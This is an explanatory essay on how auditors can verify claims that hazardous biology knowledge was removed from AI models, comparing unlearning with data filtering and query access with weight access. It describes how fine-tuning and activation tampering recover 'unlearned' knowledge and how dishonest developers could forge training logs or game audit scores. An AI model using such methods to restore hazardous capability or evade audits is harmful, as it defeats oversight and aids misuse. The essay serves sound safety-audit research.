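# What access an auditor needs to verify that knowledge was removed from an AI model

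## What the auditor is asked to verify, and the kinds of access

Developers of large AI models sometimes state that a model lacks certain dangerous knowledge, either because they removed it after training or because they kept it out of the training data. An auditor tests such a statement independently of the developer, and can be a company, a research group or a public body. Suppose a developer reports that its new model no longer has biology knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and a regulator wants an auditor to check. The auditor can question the model, but what else it needs depends on exactly what the claim means and how the developer tried to make it true.

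Real claims tend to be vaguer than this one. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models for anyone to download in 2025, it said it had filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of what a malicious user could make of the same models, adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Filtered data can therefore still contain hazardous material, and nobody outside the company can tell from these two statements how much remained. Stella Biderman, a researcher who works on such filtering, complained to Fortune (2025) that AI companies could certainly filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". Whether they do matters because, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers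 have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, which they cannot undo.

### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, usually billions of them. During training, the developer runs the network over a huge amount of text, measures how badly it predicted each token, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The *gradient* is the list of those directions. The weights store whatever the model keeps from its training text. *Activations* are temporary values that the network computes layer by layer while it processes one input. An auditor who can read them may find traces of a fact that never reaches the output.

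A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment. Developers save many of them during *pretraining*, the long initial training on general text. They save more during *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. If the developer later applies a procedure to remove knowledge, the copy saved just before it is the *pre-removal checkpoint*.

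*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can cleanly locate the weights that hold one document or one fact, so deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database.

### Unlearning after training, filtering before it

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge. The developer assembles a *forget set*, the data whose influence should go, and a *retain set*, the data whose influence should stay. Most methods then train the model further to make a weighted sum small, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write in a general form:

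$$\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

The term $L_f$ is small when the model does badly on the forget set, $L_r$ is small when it does well on the retain set, and $\Omega$ penalises moving too far from the original weights. The coefficients set how much each term counts. None of the terms measures whether the knowledge has left the weights.

The strict standard is a comparison with retraining. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, count a procedure as approximate unlearning if

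$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_{D\setminus F}$ is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that could result, since training involves chance. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. The retrained model is the purest example of a *reference model*, a model known not to have learned the target knowledge, which an auditor can compare with the model under test. Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive.

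This standard fits a request to delete one person's records much better than it fits hazardous biology. Xu and colleagues point out that a capability may derive from records nobody has identified, so a convenient forget set leaves out some of the contributing documents. Bogen and colleagues go further, arguing that removal in the strict sense applies to discrete pieces of training data, while "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model can assemble from many innocent ones. Yoon and colleagues conclude that researchers should keep the word "unlearning" for data deletion and use other names for the rest. They would exclude work scored on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of proxy knowledge for weapons-related biology, chemistry and cyber skills, because lower scores there show a suppressed capability and don't show whether a defined set of documents still influences the model.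 Safety researchers still mostly use the word in the broader sense, and a regulator worried about weapons has reason to care about the capability more than about any list of files. But the developer has to say whether it is claiming that certain documents no longer influence the model or that the model cannot supply the knowledge, since either claim can be true without the other.

In *filtering*, the developer removes hazardous text from the training data before training the model. Anthropic has tried this with a classifier that flags information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its reason is that removing harmful content later, by unlearning, can be hard to do without damaging other abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered models, starts from the premise that attackers will have much more trouble drawing out knowledge that the model never had the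 chance to learn. The University of Oxford (2025), announcing the study, contrasts denying a model the knowledge with suppressing it afterwards.

Unlearning and data filtering leave an auditor with different evidence. With unlearning, there is an earlier version of the model that certainly had the knowledge, and the auditor has to determine how much of it remains in the later version. A model trained on filtered data has no earlier version that held the knowledge, so the evidence is mostly in the data: what the filter was designed to remove, where the developer set its threshold, and what got through.

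### Why a wrong answer settles little

*Removal* means the knowledge is gone from the weights, while *suppression* means it is still there but does not show in ordinary use. The distinction matters for safety because anyone who steals or downloads the weights can spend as long as they like trying to recover suppressed knowledge.

If a model gets an auditor's virology question wrong, it may never have learned the answer. But Yoon and colleagues describe several methods, all called unlearning, that could produce the same error while leaving the knowledge in place. Some lower the probability of particular outputs. Others distort the activations on targeted questions until the model becomes confused, or overwrite a true association with a false one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, notes that true removal often means modifying all the weights, which is hard at scale and can make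 the model less useful. Developers therefore have a practical motive to use these methods instead.

A refusal is even weaker evidence. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the biosecurity testers several variants of a model, all using the same checkpoint. One had the full production safeguards, another had the biological classifiers around the model switched off, and a "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards at all. The testers could not infer what the weights hold from a refusal by the production variant, since the railfree variant has the same weights.

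*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the term "shallow unlearning" for a model whose outputs have changed while the information persists in its internal representations, and criticises current audits for checking little beyond the outputs. Even a test designed for auditing can fail to distinguish suppression from removal. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) defines auditability through a comparison that requires access to both the original and the unlearned model. The system it proposes drafts answers with the original model and rejects any draft that the comparison flags. By the definitions above, this is suppression however well the system scores, because it still uses the original weights to produce its answers.

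A model may answer a question correctly even if the developer's claim is true. A model retrained without the forget set may still get some questions right by generalising from other material. A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and a product that searches the web or a document store can retrieve it. So the auditor has to establish whether the claim covers the model alone or the whole product, and what score a model trained without the forget set would get.

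### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for an auditor's access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With *black-box* access, the auditor designs inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities of output tokens or some of the activations. *White-box* access gives the auditor full use of the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it.

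Casper and colleagues add two categories. *De facto white-box* access lets the auditor run any procedure on the model through an interface that prevents copying the weights. In their list of auditing techniques, only copying the weights requires full white-box access. *Outside-the-box* access covers everything around the model: documents, source code, training data, training settings and the developer's internal test results. It does not substitute for access to the model, and an auditor can have either without the other.

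Casper and colleagues' argument against relying on queries applies directly to removal. A finite number of queries can prove that a model has some knowledge, because one good answer is enough, but without further assumptions it can never prove that the knowledge is missing, as a removal claim requires. Access to the model's internals gives the auditor a different sort of evidence. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. If no classifier that reads the model's internal representations can tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against political flattery than any number of transcripts without it. The same reasoning applies to knowledge of virology, although they concede that the tools for reading internals are imperfect. Auditors can also fine-tune the model, since a little further training can expose dormant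 abilities.

### Three dimensions and three levels

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate how deeply an auditor may look into the model from the information the auditor gets about it and the time allowed for testing. They combine the three into levels that they think match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each level also includes information on deployment, internal tests and safeguards, which the table leaves out.

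| Level | Access to the model | Information on training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, to checkpoints from various points in training and to a version without harmlessness training; reasoning text; safety filters on or off | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, control of sampling, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Same as AL1 | At least 20 business days |
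| AL3 | AL2, plus full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss function, full access to the safety filters | Breakdown of dataset contents; details of how the developer selected data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues designed these levels for testing whether a model can do something dangerous, and they only partly suit audits of removal claims. AL1 already includes checkpoints from "various points" in training, but the auditor can only query them, and they may not include the copy saved just before unlearning. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, which allows a *relearning audit*, in which the auditor trains the model further and measures how fast and how far the knowledge returns. Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as white-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box unless the auditor also writes the loss function,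 the formula that defines what training rewards. An audit report that says only "grey-box" therefore doesn't tell the reader whether the auditor could fine-tune the model. Activations are on the general list of grey-box tools, but the levels don't include them until AL3.

The gap is widest for filtering claims. Under "substantial" disclosure, the taxonomy includes an estimate of how much dual-use data, meaning data with both legitimate and harmful uses, got past the filters. A regulator would want that estimate for gpt-oss, but AL2 leaves it out because no frontier company appears to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. The taxonomy also mentions controlled searches of the training data, but even AL3's list omits them. A regulator who simply asked for "AL2" would get the developer's own account of what it excluded and no direct way to check it against the data.

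None of the access levels explicitly includes the forget set or a reference model. Casper and colleagues come closer when they observe that auditors can better judge an attempted repair if they have the fine-tuning data and both the old and new weights. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to audit a public model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter and released without the forget set. They had another AI model write the questions and kept the 35 that separated the original model from the unlearned one, which they could do only because they had both models.

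*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) proposes access bands for unlearning, though for the narrower case of deleting records used in fine-tuning. The lowest band covers the outputs and losses of the released model, the next adds the checkpoint from before the deletion, and only the highest adds weights and gradients. This order is as much legal as technical, because a regulator may be entitled to hold both checkpoints and an ordinary customer is not. The paper also separates questions that a single verdict tends to blur, such as whether results changed on the forget set but not on the retain set, and whether the model is still useful. The last question matters because a procedure that ruins the whole model would pass many tests of forgetting.

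The items an auditor might request for a removal claim follow from all this.

| Item | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| The model without refusal training or safety filters | Does the model lack the knowledge, or does a safeguard withhold it? |
| Pre-removal checkpoint | What did the model know before, and what did the procedure change? |
| Reference model | How does a model that never learned the material do on the same tests? |
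| Forget set and retain set | What did the developer try to take out, and what did it mean to keep? |
| Description and code of the removal method | Where would this method leave knowledge behind? |
| Fine-tuning on data of the auditor's choice | How much further training brings the knowledge back? |
| Activations, gradients and weights | Does knowledge remain inside that the answers do not show? |
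| Filter rules, estimates of what passed, searches of the training data | Did the hazardous text really stay out? |
| Computing power and working days | How hard could the auditor look before reporting that nothing was there? |

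## Formal results: when the removal method must be disclosed as well as the model

A developer's objection to disclosing its removal method has some force when its claim is about what the model can do, and much less when the claim is about which data shaped the model. If a model fails every virology question, and still fails after further training, how the developer achieved this seems not to matter. Of everything an auditor might request, the method is therefore what a developer can most plausibly keep private. Several formal results bear on this objection.

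### The same weights from different data

A developer cannot prove that certain documents no longer influence a model by disclosing its weights alone, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. The usual definition counts a record as unlearned if training without it could have produced the model's weights, but the same weights could often have come from training that included the record.

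The reason is that each training step uses the average gradient of a whole batch of examples. Only the average reaches the weights, so two different batches with the same average have the same effect. Suppose one batch contained a document that the developer has promised to remove. If the developer can find a second batch, without the document, whose average gradient is nearly the same, it can claim to have used the second. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They treat a training log as a list of checkpoints $w_t$ and batches $x_t$. A forged log keeps every checkpoint and swaps in substitute batches $\tilde{x}_t$ such that

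$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, \tilde{x}_t)\rVert \le \epsilon$$

Here $g$ is the training rule and $\epsilon$ is the error a verifier has to tolerate because computers round numbers and different hardware adds them in different orders.

The proof that substitutes exist relies on averaging. If the gradients of single examples have variance $\sigma^2$, the average over $b$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/b$. As batches grow, their averages get closer to the same value, so any batch can replace any other. Real batches are finite, so Thudi and colleagues also tried forging on a small network that reads handwritten digits, replacing the batches that contained one chosen image. They searched randomly through other batches of 1,000 images and found substitutes with an error of about $10^{-6}$. Even when they drew the substitutes from a pool of only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error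 stayed below $10^{-4}$.

An auditor cannot establish which data a model was trained on from its final weights, or even from a full series of checkpoints. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make about unlearning is that it ran a particular algorithm. The algorithm must have properties that ensure removal, and the developer must be able to prove that it ran the algorithm correctly.

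### Data history and present capability

The result is less of a problem for audits of hazardous knowledge, because a model's present capability depends only on its weights and on what a user does with them, and forging the log leaves the weights unchanged. If the model could answer advanced virology questions before the forgery, it still can, and an auditor with a good capability test will get the same result whatever the log contains. However, the auditor cannot determine from the weights whether particular documents were used in training.

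A clean history does not guarantee a harmless model either. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes a model that can be made to reproduce a hidden text even after correctly executed unlearning. The documents that trigger the leak look ordinary and belong to the retain set, so the procedure protects them. A single prompt then recovers the text word for word, and none of the deployable audits in the study flags it. The study also describes the opposite case, in which every *membership* test (a test of whether a record was in the training data) flags a text but its extraction attacks fail to recover it. Gulati and Wunder caution that when a membership test performs at chance level, that particular detector cannot separate the removed records from unseen ones, but a stronger attack still might.

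However, a regulator cannot ignore how a model was made. OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data for gpt-oss is a claim about that process. Queries alone cannot prove that knowledge is missing, and a credible account of how the developer made the model is one of the few other kinds of evidence available.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) treats definitions of unlearning based on retraining as generally not auditable, and replaces them with a condition of statistical independence that a tester can check on outputs. Combined with a limit on lost usefulness, this condition implies approximate unlearning in the older sense. An auditor could test the condition without trusting anyone's log, but it still concerns a specified dataset and not a capability.

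### Catching a dishonest developer

The threat that forging poses to a real audit depends on the size of $\epsilon$. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the errors that arise when recomputing the training logs of four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, honest recomputation on the same type of hardware was off by no more than about $10^{-6}$, while forgeries that replaced whole batches were off by at least 10,000 times the honest error. The gap narrowed in bfloat16, a less precise number format. Forgeries that replaced only one example in a batch of 100 then matched the honest error, but only sometimes, and a forger has to succeed every time the example recurs in training.

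But this reply to Thudi and colleagues requires the developer to disclose more. With the original hardware, software and random seeds, and with automatic speed tuning switched off, recomputation gave no error, so any discrepancy would be suspicious. On a different graphics processor, an honest log could be off by $10^{-6}$. An auditor that had set its threshold at $10^{-8}$ after trials on its own machine would reject an honest developer. To check a log, the auditor therefore needs the batches, the checkpoints and a description of the machines.

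*The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives theoretical support for the same reply. It proves that, under a condition on the data distribution, random sampling will almost never find a data point that could forge a given update, unless an adversary has engineered the data. But a dishonest developer might engineer the data.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, found a method that leaves no error to detect. The dishonest provider retrains using only retained data, but selects batches that push the model roughly where the removed data would have pushed it. The log accurately records that training, so a verifier who recomputes it finds nothing wrong even at $\epsilon = 0$. The method also passed a *backdoor* check, in which the data owner plants marked examples in advance, asks for their removal and then tests whether the model still reacts to the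 mark. On three image datasets, the dishonest provider's model passed with a probability of at least 0.997, about the same as for honest retraining. A second method, which needs less computation, rewrites the old training log. It kept most errors below $10^{-3}$, but the backdoor check caught it almost every time.

In their own measurements on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the original model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 100 on the images marked for removal. Honest retraining brought this down to 83.6. The undetectable method, which passed every check, scored between 82.4 and 83.8, so it retained hardly anything measurable beyond what honest retraining leaves. The method that needs less computation kept the full 100 but failed a test of behaviour. These are small image classifiers, and a language model might behave differently, but the figures suggest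 that even a successful fraud about data history need not preserve much capability.

An auditor could also keep the provider from choosing the batches freely. Zhang and colleagues point out that the fraud depends on this choice and would be impossible if every step used the whole dataset. The effect should be similar if the auditor supplied the random seed that fixes the batch order, or if the provider committed to one beforehand. This has to be arranged before the retraining starts, so an auditor called in just before release would be too late.

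### Queries can leak too

Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, prove that for a simple class of models, an audit that uses only queries cannot be both reliable and private. A developer that allows only queries in order to protect its secrets may therefore still reveal some of them. The leak they study concerns the retained data, which is not the subject of the audit. They assume that the developer and the auditor both already know the forget set.

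They model cheating as doing part of the job. If $\Delta$ is the change that honest unlearning would make to the weights $\theta$, a developer with honesty $\eta$ releases $\theta + \eta\Delta$. An honest developer has $\eta = 1$, and one who does nothing has $\eta = 0$. The auditor sends a fixed number of queries and receives output probabilities with some random noise. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it passes a cheat and $\alpha'$ the probability that it fails an honest developer. Let $\beta$ be its advantage over guessing when it tries to tell whether a particular record $z$ was among the retained data. Then, as the training set grows,

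$$\beta \ge \min(\kappa, 1)\,(1 - \alpha - \alpha') - o(1), \qquad \kappa = \frac{|\rho|}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\lVert g_z\rVert}{\lVert G_f\rVert}$$

The vector $g_z$ is the gradient of the record $z$, and $G_f$ is the summed gradient of the forget set, with lengths adjusted for the curvature of the loss. The number $\rho$, between −1 and 1, measures how closely the two are aligned, and $o(1)$ is a remainder that shrinks to zero. An audit that never errs has $\alpha + \alpha' = 0$, so its advantage on $z$ is at least $\min(\kappa, 1)$. An audit that reveals nothing about $z$ must have error rates that add up to one, which is no better than random guessing.

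Intuitively, an unfinished unlearning step and the presence of one extra record both shift the weights slightly. A query that can detect the first shift will also detect the second when the two shifts are in similar directions.

The assumptions are strong. The loss must be strongly convex in the weights, so that training has a single best solution, as in regularised logistic regression. The unlearning method must be a single corrective step computed from a formula. The auditor must choose its queries without reference to $z$, and $\rho$ must not be zero. Language models break the first assumption, and their unlearning methods generally break the second. Tang and colleagues observed the same tension in 128 neural networks trained on shopping records and 32 trained on small images, but they have no proof for neural networks. They also advise reading the bound as evidence that a leak exists,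 since the leaks they measured were larger than the bound.

In the experiments, most records were barely exposed ($\rho$ was close to zero), but a few that resembled the forget set were much more exposed. In an audit of removed biology, the exposed records would probably be retained texts close to the forbidden topic. The harm would be slight if these were published virology papers but serious if they were patient records. Extra noise in the answers does not change the trade-off, because the auditor can compensate by asking more questions. The developer also cannot simply forbid queries that touch retained records, since the list of forbidden queries would reveal which records it had kept. Query-only access therefore protects privacy less than developers may suppose, and withholding the method does not fix this.

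### Testing the algorithm instead of the model

If the auditable object is the algorithm, as Thudi and colleagues argue, an auditor needs a way to test one. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built a statistical test for *certified* unlearning. The designers of a certified method promise a limit on how far the unlearned model $X$ can differ from the reference model $Y$. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes, the promise is

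$$\Pr[X \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged. This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the rounding error above. With $\delta = 0$, a value of $\varepsilon = 0$ means that the two are statistically identical. At $\varepsilon = 1$ an outcome can be up to 2.7 times likelier under one than under the other, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ about 148 times. By $\varepsilon = 50$ the promise is practically empty. The test sets $\delta$ to zero and looks for evidence that the true $\varepsilon$ is larger than the designers say.

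1. The auditor divides the candidate data into batches and picks half of the batches at random.
2. It trains a model on the retain set plus the chosen half, then runs the unlearning algorithm to remove that half. The model never sees the other half.
3. From the outputs of the finished model, a predictor guesses which batches the model learned and then unlearned, and which it never saw. It makes $r$ guesses, half of each kind, and may abstain on the remaining batches.
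4. The auditor repeats this with new random choices and averages the number of correct guesses. After perfect unlearning the predictor should average about $r/2$, as if guessing blindly.
5. A theorem turns any excess over $r/2$ into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ that holds with 95 per cent confidence.

The auditor must therefore be able to run both the training and unlearning algorithms many times on data it chooses. It must also know the starting weights and the order of the data. It does not have to read the code, so a developer could in principle supply a working copy of its method without explaining it.

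Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited heuristic methods, which carry no guarantee for neural networks, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and on the lines of characters in Shakespeare. They obtained these lower bounds on $\varepsilon$:

| Method | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, forget set from mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based: one corrective step computed from the curvature of the loss, plus noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
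| Further training on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Training to raise the error on the forget set, then on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |

Of these three methods, only the Hessian-based one had a guarantee that the audit could falsify. Its designers proved the guarantee for convex losses, and the audit showed that it does not carry over to a neural network. The other two methods had no stated $\varepsilon$, and the audit shows that any valid $\varepsilon$ for them would have to be large. Two certified methods, model clipping and rewind-to-delete, had bounds low enough to be consistent with their guarantees. For language models, *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* also reports that an auditor can still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence.

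Passing the test is weak evidence, because the test evidently had little power against model clipping. The bound for that method stayed near zero even when the promised $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything meaningful.

Settings mattered as much as the choice of algorithm, so the name of the method alone gives an auditor very little information. One heuristic alternates ordinary training on the retain set with steps that push the model away from the forget set. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues tripled the weight of the forgetting steps on Shakespeare and lengthened the forgetting phase from four passes through the data to seven, the bound fell from 13.15 to 0.17. On CIFAR-100, with the forget set drawn from mostly separate classes, the bound rose from 0 to 66 when a forgetting step followed every fourth retain step rather than every retain step.

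The test can't be applied directly to large models because nobody will pretrain a frontier language model 60 times for an audit. Each heuristic method took that many runs, 50 to calibrate the predictor and 10 to test it, and every run included training from scratch. For model clipping, the predictor needed 50 runs for each of 20 possible choices of batches, and the total came to 1,100 runs. A developer would also have to show that the audited algorithm produced the released model, which brings back the problem of logs.

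### What the method tells a tester

If a developer claims only that a model lacks a capability, none of these theorems implies that the developer must disclose anything. In practice, disclosing the removal method would still help an auditor with limited time decide where to look first.

Tiwary and colleagues class RMU, a widely used method, among those that act on activations, because it steers text from the forget set towards a neutral internal state. A tester who knows that the developer applied RMU, and at which layer, can examine the earlier layers, where the knowledge may be intact, or concentrate further training on the layers that changed. If the developer instead trained the model on a fixed set of questions and answers, rephrasing or reformatting the questions is a more promising start.

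The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the weights can have moved. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\gamma$, $K$ steps and gradients capped at length $c$, the distance from the pre-removal checkpoint is at most $\gamma c K$. A very short distance is a reason to suspect suppression, although a long one does not prove removal, since the weights may have moved in directions unrelated to the knowledge. The planned number of steps also helps the auditor check whether the developer stopped the unlearning early, which is how Tang and colleagues simulated a dishonest developer in their neural-network experiments.

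Work on models with public weights shows how much such settings can matter in an attack. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a way of restricting weapons-related knowledge and described it as the first to remain robust under the rigorous red-teaming (simulated attack) its developers considered. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this safeguard and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or fine-tuning configuration, could defeat the protection. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about such defences. A tester who knows which attacks the developer tried can start with different ones, rather than risk unknowingly repeating the developer's evaluation and getting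 the same reassuring result.

### Update logs

An auditor who needs the method also needs some assurance that the developer used the method disclosed. One proposal is to keep a tamper-evident log, as the AuditableLLM framework does for language models. It records each update to the model with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the record and the previous fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint and breaks the chain from that point on.

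Such a log shows that nobody has edited the entries since the developer made them, but not that they were true at the time or that the developer logged every training run. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, assumes a dishonest provider who controls the whole training process and can alter the audit logs or fine-tune the final model to pass the checks. A hash chain helps detect later alteration only if an outsider holds a copy of the fingerprints, and it can't reveal unlogged fine-tuning unless the auditor also confirms that the model in service matches the last entry.

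Stronger schemes prove that the computation took place as recorded. Some use secure hardware. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out certain steps without revealing the data. Zhang and colleagues' undetectable method would pass a proof of computation alone, because their provider does perform every step it records. *zkUnlearner* therefore adds defences against two published ways of picking substitute batches, including the one Zhang and colleagues used. But even a perfect proof that the developer ran 500 steps of RMU on a given forget set does not show whether those steps removed the knowledge.

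### The case for a method-blind audit

A developer can fairly object that an audit should judge only the resulting model. Scores are comparable if every model faces the same tests. An auditor who tailors attacks to each disclosed method will probably break the models of the most forthcoming developers most often, which would give developers a reason to disclose as little as possible. An audit that ignores the method also treats unlearned and filtered models alike, which suits a regulator who cares only about what the released model can do.

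The other objection to disclosing the removal method is confidentiality. A removal recipe may have taken months to develop and may qualify as a trade secret, and an auditor who leaks it gives attackers the same shortcuts it gave the auditor. According to *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026), someone who has the full training data, both versions of the model and the largely deterministic procedure could also, in theory, identify the forget set by exhaustive search. Deepak, Mou and colleagues warn in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that inferring what a developer chose to unlearn can reveal its internal policies as well as sensitive data.

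Audits are possible without disclosure of the removal method, and two 2024 proposals do not require it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose metrics for auditing unlearning with queries alone. In the scheme of *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024), a trusted third party asks the provider for the trained model and tries to recover particular samples from it.

The fairness objection is persuasive for comparing developers, but much less so for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Attackers do not apply equal effort to every model, and someone who has downloaded the weights can repeatedly guess the removal method. Confidentiality is a reason to limit who sees the method, or to let the auditor run it without reading it, but it doesn't justify withholding the method when the developer's claim is about data history, because the audit is then mostly of the method itself.

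An outside auditor has good reason to keep its own tests secret, because a developer who knew the scoring formula could train the model to improve its score. Tiwary and colleagues score an unlearned model by how much less probability it assigns to the forget-set answers than the original model did. When they trained models to improve this score, three methods that had failed their audit gained more than 0.3 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

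Testing in two stages can largely meet both sides' concerns. The auditor first runs a common set of tests without knowing the method, and records the scores. The developer then discloses the algorithm, the layers and the settings, and the auditor spends its remaining time on attacks designed for them. The auditor reports the two results separately, so that a developer who discloses the method fully does not look worse than one who withholds details. For a decision about releasing the weights, the second result should count for more, because it comes closer to what a patient attacker would eventually find.

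## Experiments comparing queries with access to activations and weights

How much an auditor finds in that second stage depends on how much access it has to the model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked the same unlearned models with prompts and with *model tampering*, which alters a model's activations or weights. For most of the unlearning methods they tested, an auditor limited to prompts would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from one allowed to tamper.

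### Eight unlearning methods and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta. Each method trained on 1,600 biology passages from the WMDP forget set, with up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as the retain set. They took eight checkpoints per method, for a total of 64 models, and added a public model made with TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. These 65 models are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because they all descend from one base model and checkpoints from the same run are related.

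Five of the attacks modified the prompt. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to decide which tokens to swap into an adversarial text. BEAST chooses tokens by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model. In PAIR, a second language model writes and repeatedly revises a suffix. The fifth attack added a human-written note that presented the questions as part of a verified answer key.

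Two of the six tampering attacks perturbed the model's embeddings or activations, and one pruned (deleted) the 15 per cent of weights that mattered least. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. Each attack had to use the same prompt or alteration for all questions, so that it could not succeed by forcing a particular answer to a particular question.

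The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, for the best checkpoint of each method. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 0.25. If an attacked model scores $a$, it shows this share of the original model's above-chance knowledge:

$$\frac{a - 0.25}{0.70 - 0.25}$$

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share shown after prompts | Share shown after tampering | Quality of written answers (MT-Bench, 0 to 1) |
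|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 7% | 91% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 29% | 102% | 0.76 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 16% | 87% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 20% | 71% | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 31% | 87% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 11% | 89% | 0.71 |
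| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 4% | 93% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 9% | 24% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, which redirects the activations that forbidden topics produce, had the best balance of forgetting and general usefulness. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.45 above chance. After it, the model scored 0.28 under the best prompt attack, which is 0.03 above chance, or about 7 per cent of the original margin. Under the best tampering attack it scored 0.66, or about 91 per cent of that margin. An auditor using only prompts would have reported that almost all of the knowledge was gone.

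ELM trains the model to answer as someone without expertise would. Prompts recovered 29 per cent of the lost score and tampering recovered 102 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 because attacks also raise the score of the original model, which has forgotten nothing. Tampering raised that score to 0.71 and prompts raised it to 0.75. Measured against these higher scores, prompts recovered 26 per cent and tampering 100 per cent for ELM, compared with 6 and 89 per cent for representation rerouting, so tampering still recovered much more than prompts under both methods.

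GCG and AutoPrompt need gradients, so the column for prompt attacks does not measure black-box access. An auditor who can only send queries would have to do without these attacks or reuse prompts found on another model. The auditor's results could be no better than those in the table and might be worse.

Most of the recovery came from very short fine-tuning runs. One training step on 64 biology texts from WMDP's retain set, which is meant to be harmless, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but the settings they list include runs of 50 steps on 400 examples. An auditor who is allowed to read and change activations but not fine-tune should not expect to recover 91 per cent.

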